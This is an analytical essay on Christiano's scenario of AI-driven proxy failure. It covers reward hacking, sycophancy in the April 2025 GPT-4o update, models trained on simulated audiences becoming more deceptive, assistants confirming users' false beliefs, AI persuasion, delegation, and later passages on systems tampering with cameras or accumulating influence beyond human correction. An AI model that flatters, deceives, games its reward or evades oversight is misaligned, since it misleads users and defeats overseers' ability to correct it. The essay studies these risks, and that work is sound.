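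Institutions also revise last year's policy instead of choosing among fresh alternatives, so their search resembles reinforcement learning more than best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so many small improvements can change behaviour a lot.

The range of possible actions is harder to carry over. An assistant that only writes reports can mislead readers, but one that runs a complaints office can also delete complaints. KL divergence depends only on how much the probabilities of actions change, so making a one-in-a-thousand phrase routine adds the same 6.9 nats as making a one-in-a-thousand deletion of records routine. If a system uses a new tool to do something it could never do before, the old probability is zero, so the divergence is infinite however harmful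 or harmless the action is. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model, the right limit on an agent's capability makes the results both safe and valuable. But no current measure of optimization pressure captures how much harm newly available actions could do, so developers cannot determine that limit from a number of nats.

The experiments also differ from a society in that their gold model and answer keys stayed fixed while the optimizer worked. In practice, an optimized system changes the data that people later use to judge it, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this shift to a feedback loop. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a small version in which one model writes and grades its own drafts, so its grades can rise while the work drifts from its purpose.

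Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can delay the fall in true value. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Ten rounds add 2.3βd and a hundred add 4.6βd, so each further round helps less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

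The calculation assumes that each new round of feedback is as reliable as the last. If residents have stopped filing complaints because the form discouraged them, retraining on this year's complaints will train the system as if its methods worked. Neither the number of candidates nor the KL divergence measures this loss of reliability, and no current metric shows how much an optimizer has altered the judgements people use to correct it.

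## How much pressure deployed AI systems apply

In a laboratory, researchers choose the number of candidates or training steps, so they know how much pressure they apply. Companies rarely publish such figures for the systems they sell, which face pressure from three sources. Developers apply training pressure when they reward a model for scoring well. Companies add to it through product testing, when they compare versions on real users and keep the one with better metrics. Market selection adds more, because firms with profitable systems grow and rivals copy them. The pressure premise concerns the combined effect of all three.

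### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

A social media feed typically ranks posts by how likely the user is to click, reply or keep reading. Engagement is the proxy, and the true goal is what users would want from the feed on reflection. If a feed shows the top 50 of 1,000 candidate posts, it selects the top 5%, which is log 20, or about 3 nats, of selection. Training the ranking model adds further selection.

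In a 2023 field experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The experiment had nearly 5,000 participants, and the topics on which opinion moved most included the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). The algorithm also changed which accounts people followed, so some of its influence could continue after they stopped using it. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on partisanship.

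The experiment matters here because a feed that raised engagement also changed what people thought about a war, which they had not asked it to do. Becoming more conservative or more liberal is not a harm in itself, but other studies come closer to measuring harm. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that a ranking that rewarded engagement and personalized the results made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme material. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rerank hostile and antidemocratic posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Ten days of this changed how people felt about the opposing party.

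The largest of these experiments suggests that the harm can be avoided with little loss of engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the browser extension used, which reordered posts on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternative rankings reduced polarization but not engagement. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and these did not include mental health or support for partisan violence.

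This result is also evidence of how much pressure the platforms apply. In the limited-budget models, a fully optimized proxy leaves no slack, so improving an omitted feature lowers the proxy. Outside researchers reduced polarization without lowering engagement, so the platforms had apparently not pushed engagement to its limit. However, the extension changed only what individual users saw. If a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, people who write posts would adapt to it, and the slack might shrink.

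### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a clear case of proxy failure in a product. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the failure through training and testing. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

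Product testing then failed to stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares versions on a small group of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

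OpenAI does not disclose how much weight the new signal had or how long the model was trained on it, so outsiders cannot calculate the training pressure. The test applied very little pressure, since choosing the better of two versions amounts to about 0.2 nats by the best-of-n formula. It still favored the worse version because its ratings rewarded the same mistake as the training ratings, so it added little protection as a second check.

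OpenAI began releasing the update to users on April 24 and started to withdraw it on April 28. The company gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in between. Some may have suffered serious harm, but the episode lasted only days, and OpenAI could still restore the previous version.

### Models tuned on simulated buyers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results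 for deception and other harmful content.

The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
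| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The pressure was mild, since each round of selection was between only two messages and the models trained on the data once. Harmful content still became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

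The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, so the false claims cannot have helped much. On social media, Llama won more often and spread less disinformation. Training for approval therefore seems to make models less truthful in many cases, but they did not need to be dishonest to win.

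### Chatbot users who defer

An assistant can also affect its users' judgement when they ask it to decide things for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude to rate each conversation.

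Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the assistant confirmed something the user already suspected. In some of these, it told users they were right that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users ended relationships or lost money. The researchers regard the 0.048% figure as a lower bound, because people often act after the conversation ends and never mention it.

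These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the researchers also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't establish why, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

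User ratings are a flawed proxy because they reward some harms that users don't notice during the conversation. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with disempowerment potential and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave fewer than average when they noticed the harm, as when they had sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it.

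To test the effect of more pressure, Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each and selected among them with a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers, which applies up to 2.5 nats of optimization pressure, barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so the preference model did little to prevent them. A developer who added raw thumbs-up ratings to such a proxy, as OpenAI did, could raise the rate.

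### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments indicate how much an AI system could change people's minds if someone optimized it to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

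Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could hardly tell false claims from accurate ones, since the share of false claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

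A campaign that trained a model on changed opinions would therefore reward it for the volume of information it gives and penalize it little for falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues instead instructed general-purpose models to persuade through information, so their results describe what these models can do before anyone applies further pressure.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, the AI raised about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus for Save the Children than a neutral chat did, over three times the gain of about 7 pence from professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single 15-minute conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's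 judgement. But millions of people talk to the same few assistants every week, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated persuasion accumulates faster than it fades.

### Workplaces that count output

Companies have also started to set targets for work done with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

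Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against developers gaming the target in the obvious way, by splitting work into smaller pieces. Output changed little when the mandate began. It rose as individual developers started using AI tools and gained experience with them, which suggests that the tools mattered more than the target. Heavier AI use brought diminishing returns. Over nine months, spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main coding tool, rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

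Human review did not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company's count of merged pull requests captured the gain in speed but not this decline in review. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects, and that none of their checks shows how valuable the extra code is.

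Other evidence suggests that this company is not unusual. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large sample from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, received no review. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research and development projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI's work.

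Most of the additional code that developers produce with AI tools never turns into something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With the full range of AI tools, developers recorded 180% more commits (small saved changes to the code), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. MIT Sloan's account of the research adds that downloads and user reviews did not increase correspondingly.

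Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A single stage of production with equal weights illustrates what this implies. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, and Y the finished output:

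Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises Y to about 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code raises it only to about 1.26. Most of the increase in code therefore doesn't reach customers, because people have to review and release the software first.

This is wasteful but well short of proxy failure, because the amount of useful software does not seem to have fallen even though commits stopped being a good measure of it. The human bottleneck also limits the harm, since a large amount of poor code does little damage while people still decide what to release. A company that removes the human stage to get more output would also lose that protection.

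### Which pressure is growing fastest

No one has measured the pressure from training, product testing and market selection on a common scale, so any ranking relies on indirect evidence. Product tests need real users and take time. Market selection is usually slower, since a firm has to lose customers before its methods disappear. So far it appears mostly as pressure to adopt AI at all. For example, according to He and colleagues, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. Markets have not rewarded the volume of new software alone, judging by the new apps that nobody used.

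Training has fewer limits, because a developer with more computing power can do more of it without finding more customers. It is probably growing fastest, both for this reason and because developers are bringing signals from the other two into training. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to compare finished models, then made them a reward. El and Zou did something similar with customers' choices, which would normally affect a firm only through its sales. With 20 simulated people judging messages about 1,024 products, they could collect more than 20,000 judgments without selling anything. If simulated customers become good enough to replace real ones, companies will be able to apply years of market pressure to a model before releasing it.

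### How far the harm is from what the story needs

Deployed systems have already optimized some proxies far enough to cause harm, and the GPT-4o update did so in an ordinary product cycle. The pressure premise is therefore true for modest harms, but all the harm measured so far has been bounded and nowhere near a threat to humanity's future. The evidence is better for harms that appear quickly, because a seven-week experiment or a single transcript can't show the slow loss of a skill or an institution.

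Weak pressure only partly explains these limits. People also withdrew the GPT-4o update, ignored the unwanted apps and still review most of the code at the company with the mandate. If they did less of this, the same pressure could do more harm, so today's results are a poor guide to what would happen if people delegated much more to AI systems.

It would be much stronger evidence for the premise if harm rose even as proxies improved. Suppose several AI companies randomly sampled conversations every three months and counted the users who acted on a false belief that the assistant had confirmed. Sharma and colleagues' figure of about 1 in 2,000, from one company in one week, could serve as a starting point. It would be a bad sign if the rate rose with each more heavily trained model even though the companies already tested for sycophancy, and worse if the companies that kept the rate low lost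 customers to the others.

For Christiano's story to hold, the same pattern would have to appear in institutions that govern people's lives. Police forces, regulators and ministries would report better figures each year from their AI systems, while hospital records, insurance claims and independent surveys showed conditions getting worse. In a single city, this would suggest only a badly designed target. If the two sets of figures diverged in many countries at once, and diverged more wherever institutions optimized harder, the pressure would have reached the level the story requires.

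## How much control has to be handed over

The delegation premise is that people will hand over enough control for the harm from flawed targets to affect the course of society. People can hand over a lot of work and still decide what happens, so the premise depends on what they hand over as well as how much.

### Tasks, decisions and objectives

People who delegate a task to a system still decide what to do with the result. If they delegate a decision, the system acts without anyone approving each action. If they delegate an objective, the system also determines what counts as success. The table applies these distinctions to the city's police force.

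| What the city delegates | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Drafts patrol schedules and complaint forms | Accept or reject each draft |
| Decisions | Changes the form and closes complaints | Set the targets and review the results |
| Objectives | Chooses how to measure good policing | Read the reports |

Christiano's story requires more than delegating tasks whose results people can still judge. People already routinely delegate decisions when the stakes are low. Staff at a social media company don't approve each post that a feed shows, but they choose what the feed optimizes for and can change it. OpenAI was likewise able to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update because people outside the system could see what was wrong with it.

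In both of Christiano's versions of the story, people keep choosing and revising the targets, so the story does not require them to delegate objectives formally. But they come to rely on the systems to learn how well the old targets worked and what new ones would do. Suppose a mayor replaces one measure of policing with another because the police system's own report recommends it. The mayor still has the legal power to set the objective but has lost much of the practical power. The story therefore requires that most of the institutions that govern people's lives delegate decisions to the systems, and that officials have no independent basis for revising the objectives.

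Delegation is hard to measure because a signature shows little about who is in control. An official who approves 500 recommendations a day may only be delaying them. Better evidence would be how often the official rejects a recommendation and whether the rejected ones were worse than the rest.

### How far delegation had gone by autumn 2026

The most regular figures on AI use by US businesses come from a Census Bureau survey. At the end of July 2026, 22% of businesses used AI, up 4 percentage points since the start of the year (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). The share was 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, according to a chart of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied (*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the six surveys up to the October 22 release (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau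 and “Super Intelligence”*).

Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI "in any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Estimates also differ between firms and individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

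A firm counts as a user whether AI approves its loans or transcribes its meetings, so these figures do not show how much firms delegate to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, comes closer. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help workers with their tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Cuts were more common where firms had built AI into more functions and invested more in it, but workers' own use of AI had no significant link to cuts after controlling for those two factors.

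In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Agents involve more delegation than chatbots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey from May and June, defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited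 AI with any effect on operating profit was also unchanged, at 37%.

AI developers report going much further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, but that "people still set our research priorities". By their own account, these companies have delegated most of the coding and some of the decisions, but not the objectives.

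Courts, ministries and armed forces matter more to this question than most businesses do, but these surveys barely cover them. The Census Bureau surveys only businesses, and McKinsey surveyed only about 70 to 80 people in the public and social sector. People could lose much more control over their future if one defence ministry let AI decide when to retaliate than if every shop in a country let AI reorder its stock.

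### Reasons delegation might stay limited

Human judgement is still a bottleneck in many kinds of work, as Demirer and colleagues found in their study of software developers. Organizations also change slowly. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% of those asked in 2026 said that it had. However, companies have a reason to remove a human stage that holds up the work, so the bottleneck limits delegation only while people do that stage better than AI.

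Liability is a more deliberate limit on handing over control. A doctor or company director who can be sued for a bad decision has a reason to check it, and an insurer may require them to. But liability works best when a court can trace an injury to a particular decision. If a thousand firms each make the public slightly worse informed, nobody can show which firm caused which harm.

People also own the machines, and owners can dismiss managers and replace software. Hanson and Christiano agree that most of the wealth AI produces could go to the owners of capital. Ownership gives them the right to set objectives but no independent way to judge the results. In Christiano's 2019 essay, for example, advisers mislead investors who never lose their companies.

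### The principal-agent objection

Economists have long studied delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The agent knows and does things the principal can't see. As a result, the agent can earn more than the minimum it would accept for the job, which economists call an agency rent, or the principal can get less of what it wanted, which they call an agency failure.

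In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argues that Christiano's story conflicts with this literature. Hanson finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose a business produces 100 and its owner loses 10% to agency problems, leaving 90. If more capable agents raise output to 1,000, the owner is worse off only if the loss exceeds 91%. Christiano's story seems to require losses on that scale across society.

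Hanson lists conditions that economists have found to make agency harder, including hidden information, noisy outcomes, and agents who are unique or can easily coordinate, but intelligence is not among them. In most models the agents are already perfectly rational, and the losses are typically modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse choosing from a smarter pool. There is some historical support for his view. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, has observed that people have optimized more and more proxies since the industrial revolution while life kept getting better.

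AI systems differ from human agents on several of Hanson's conditions, and the differences have opposing effects. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) notes that a language model's reasoning depends partly on parameters that others can't inspect, so more is hidden. Copies of one model may also coordinate easily. But a system that anyone can copy is not unique, and competition between suppliers should reduce what any one of them can extract.

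Christiano replied that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that an agent much cleverer than the principal should have a similar effect to one with much more information. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as those about the agent's ability and effort, and that the few models with a less rational principal do not show huge extra rents. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched extensively and consulted contract theorists but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, so the literature offers little evidence about this case in either direction.

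Carlier and Davidson also note that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a principal who rewards lower carbon emissions without realizing that one way to lower them would kill everyone. Garrett replied that such a model is easy to write down, and that economists may have neglected it because its conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such perverse incentives cannot occur. Carlier and Davidson raise this point about a sudden accident with a very powerful system, but it also applies to a city that rewards fewer complaints without realizing that a longer form would reduce them. Hanson responded that real agency relationships no doubt involve plenty of such ignorance too. He argued that if models that leave it out failed to explain a large share of real agency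 problems, economists would have had ample opportunity to build models that include it.

Christiano replied to Carlier and Davidson that his story doesn't require unusually large rents. People could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems became richer faster, and so lose their share of influence over the future. For example, suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth and their holdings grow by 10% a year, while people's grow by 3%. After about 70 years, people would be nearly eight times as rich but control only half of all wealth.

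This answers Hanson's objection but weakens the claim that proxies alone could cause the catastrophe. An AI system that saves its rents and later spends them on its own aims is seeking influence. If no system does that, human owners keep the wealth, and people lose the difference between the results they asked for and the results they get. That loss is an agency failure, which Hanson expects to stay in proportion. A defender of the proxy-only story therefore has to rely mostly on ignorance of harmful actions, or on harm to people outside the principal-agent relationship.

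### Whether competition removes the human check

Christiano extended Hanson's example to make the argument about outsiders. The young monarch is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because the child can then keep up only by deferring to advisers whose reasons the child can't follow. Each monarch may gain from delegating, given what the other has done, even if both would prefer that neither had delegated. Critch's production web applies the same reasoning to firms. A standard model of one principal and one agent leaves out the rival, so the modest losses in that model are not evidence against this version of the argument.

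How strong the pressure is depends on what a human check costs and who bears the damage it prevents. Let c be the yearly cost of the check, p the yearly chance of an accident that the check would prevent, and L the firm's share of the damage. A firm that cares only about profit drops the check when

c > p × L.

Suppose the check costs $1 million a year and prevents a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing $500 million, of which the firm would pay $50 million. The check saves the firm an average of $0.5 million a year, which is less than its cost, so the firm drops it. It saves society as a whole an average of $5 million a year, so it is worth keeping. If courts made the firm pay for all the damage, the firm would keep it. Competition doesn't change this calculation, but it makes it harder for a conscientious firm to keep the check at a loss, since rivals without the check can charge less.

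The evidence so far is mixed. At the company with the mandate to double its code changes, human review declined and the firm saw no obvious harm. In a McKinsey survey, Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and significant value, with everyone else. The high performers were more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have determined when a model's output needs human validation. Successful firms may therefore delegate more and choose their checks more carefully, but self-reports from 92 people can't establish that either habit caused the success.

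Researchers could get better evidence by following competing firms for several years after some of them stop requiring human approval for a type of decision, such as lending or insurance claims. If the competition argument is right, the firms that drop approval will gain customers and their competitors will copy them, even where later audits find more harm to the public. If dropping approval instead loses firms money through errors and lawsuits, or if firms that keep it do just as well, delegation should stay limited without much help from regulators. Laws that require human approval in some places and not others would give a cleaner comparison, because firms would not choose which group they were in.

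Researchers would also have to test whether the remaining approvals still stop bad recommendations. They could insert recommendations they know to be bad and count how many the approvers catch. If the approvers caught most of them in ministries, courts and military commands as well as in companies, the delegation premise would be false for now, however many organizations used AI. If they caught fewer each year while handling more cases, people would be losing control over decisions they still formally made.

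## Whether people would notice and correct the drift

People who lost control of particular decisions could still avoid a catastrophe if they noticed conditions getting worse and changed course. The non-correction premise is that they would not do this in time. Several critics of Christiano's 2019 essay doubt this premise, because people have often noticed when a new technology was solving the wrong problem and stopped using it that way.

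### Dantzig's diet

The forum post *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019) takes its main example from the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm made it practical to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a computer to choose his meals.

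In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) describes using a computer to find the diet of fewer than 1,500 calories a day that would make him feel fullest. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods, and the computer's first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so every extra gallon counted as more fullness.

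Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and the next diet included two pounds of bran. He capped the bran, and the one after that included two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took the good ideas from the computer's menus and planned a diet herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

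The forum post argues more generally that people try a new method on many problems, soon find out where it fails, and keep it for the problems it solves, and that this exploration rarely does large-scale harm. According to the post, there is no sign that computers made people forget about love, honour and justice, though someone in 1950 might have worried that they would because nobody can reduce these to arithmetic.

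But the diet was unusually easy to correct. The computer only printed a list, and a person decided whether to follow it. Anyone could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was absurd, and one sip was enough to rule out the bouillon. Dantzig's repairs to the model did not produce a usable diet, because each one exposed another flaw. He ended up with a diet that worked because Anne could judge a meal without the computer. She might not have caught a menu that was slightly short of some nutrient, and Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) warns that less absurd results can be "deeply flawed in non-obvious ways".

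The forum post also argues that a gradual failure should show up early. Companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019, and the post found no particular evidence that Christiano's story had begun. This objection is weaker now, because engagement-ranked feeds and the sycophantic GPT-4o update are modest examples of such a failure. But OpenAI withdrew that update within days, so the episode is evidence of both proxy failure and correction.

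The post's remaining objection is that Christiano gives no reason to single out measurability among the weaknesses of machine learning. Machine learning also needs large datasets, so it might advance microeconomics faster than macroeconomics, since a country has at most a few hundred GDP figures. It also seems weak at learning what causes what. One could invent a disaster story about either weakness. But measurability also affects whether people notice and correct a problem. When a system reasons badly about causes, people can see its forecasts fail, but they may get no such signal when it damages something nobody measures.

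### Using AI to repair the damage

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a half-failed world would be unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he expects them to immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they have already lost the power to reverse the damage, he expects them to lose almost all control. The main exception he can imagine is that AI systems take over some countries while others solve alignment in time and stay under human control.

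If Shulman is right, the long, ambiguous decline in Part I of the essay would hardly occur. His argument does not establish which extreme is more likely, however. That depends on what "fairly well-aligned" systems do when people ask them to improve alignment. A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that such systems might aim at the wrong thing in that work too. Asking them for help would most plausibly work if they proposed solutions that people could check, but if people could check such work, supervising AI would be relatively easy anyway.

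In his Facebook example, Shulman also assumes that people who can reverse a harm will do so. Only volunteers used the browser extension whose ranking reduced polarization. To correct the harm across society, a platform would have to adopt a similar ranking for all its users.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah somewhat expected even Part I "to be solved by default", because it seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now. He thinks people could plausibly use AI systems to reason better as those systems become more capable.

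Some tools of this kind are easy to trust, such as a program that finds the original source of a claim, because users can read the source themselves. An assistant that advises a minister on whether the country is heading in a good direction is harder to check, and developers who train it on the minister's approval may get one that is merely convincing. Human reasoning would also have to improve fast enough to keep up with the systems people oversee. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, points out that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that this work is likely to be automated. People would then have fewer chances to build the understanding that Shah's remedy needs.

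### When the indicators are the proxies

Christiano did not answer Shulman's instability argument in that discussion, but his essay contains a reason to doubt it. He writes that one of the goals the automated economy optimizes is to "appear to be prosperous". People who wonder whether their society is in trouble will look at growth, reported crime and surveys of life satisfaction, and AI systems will have spent years improving those same figures.

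In a related point to Shulman about safety, he said developers could probably train systems to take only actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and that these systems would avoid killing people. But when society went badly wrong, the videos would "still look fine". People could see the problem only by understanding facts too complicated for them, and asking whether robots were killing anyone would not reveal it.

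Shulman objected that a system could tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of doing this go through stages that show hints of tampering, and that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize those hints. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. He and his critics therefore agree that people would correct overt failures for a long time, but disagree about failures without overt signs.

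Another commenter, Donald Hobson, doubts that systems learning by trial and error would often find failures of the second kind. He argues that people overlook only a small and complicated part of all possible harms, so a system would cause many obvious ones first. If it made crime report forms longer to reduce reported crime, people would quickly realize what it was doing. They would have to patch it many times before it found a method they missed, and repeated scandals would make them slower to deploy such systems.

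Patching can also leave behind mostly the faults that people don't notice. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible faults, and people would notice 950 of them. If each round of repairs removes 90% of the noticeable faults and none of the others, about 60 faults remain after two rounds, 50 of which nobody would notice. The repairs have eliminated 94% of the faults, but because the system now seems almost never to go wrong, people may trust it with more than they should. This can happen without any system learning to hide its faults. Hobson expects the remaining faults to be fairly minor, no worse than those of modern capitalism, while Christiano thinks they could lead people to lose control of their future.

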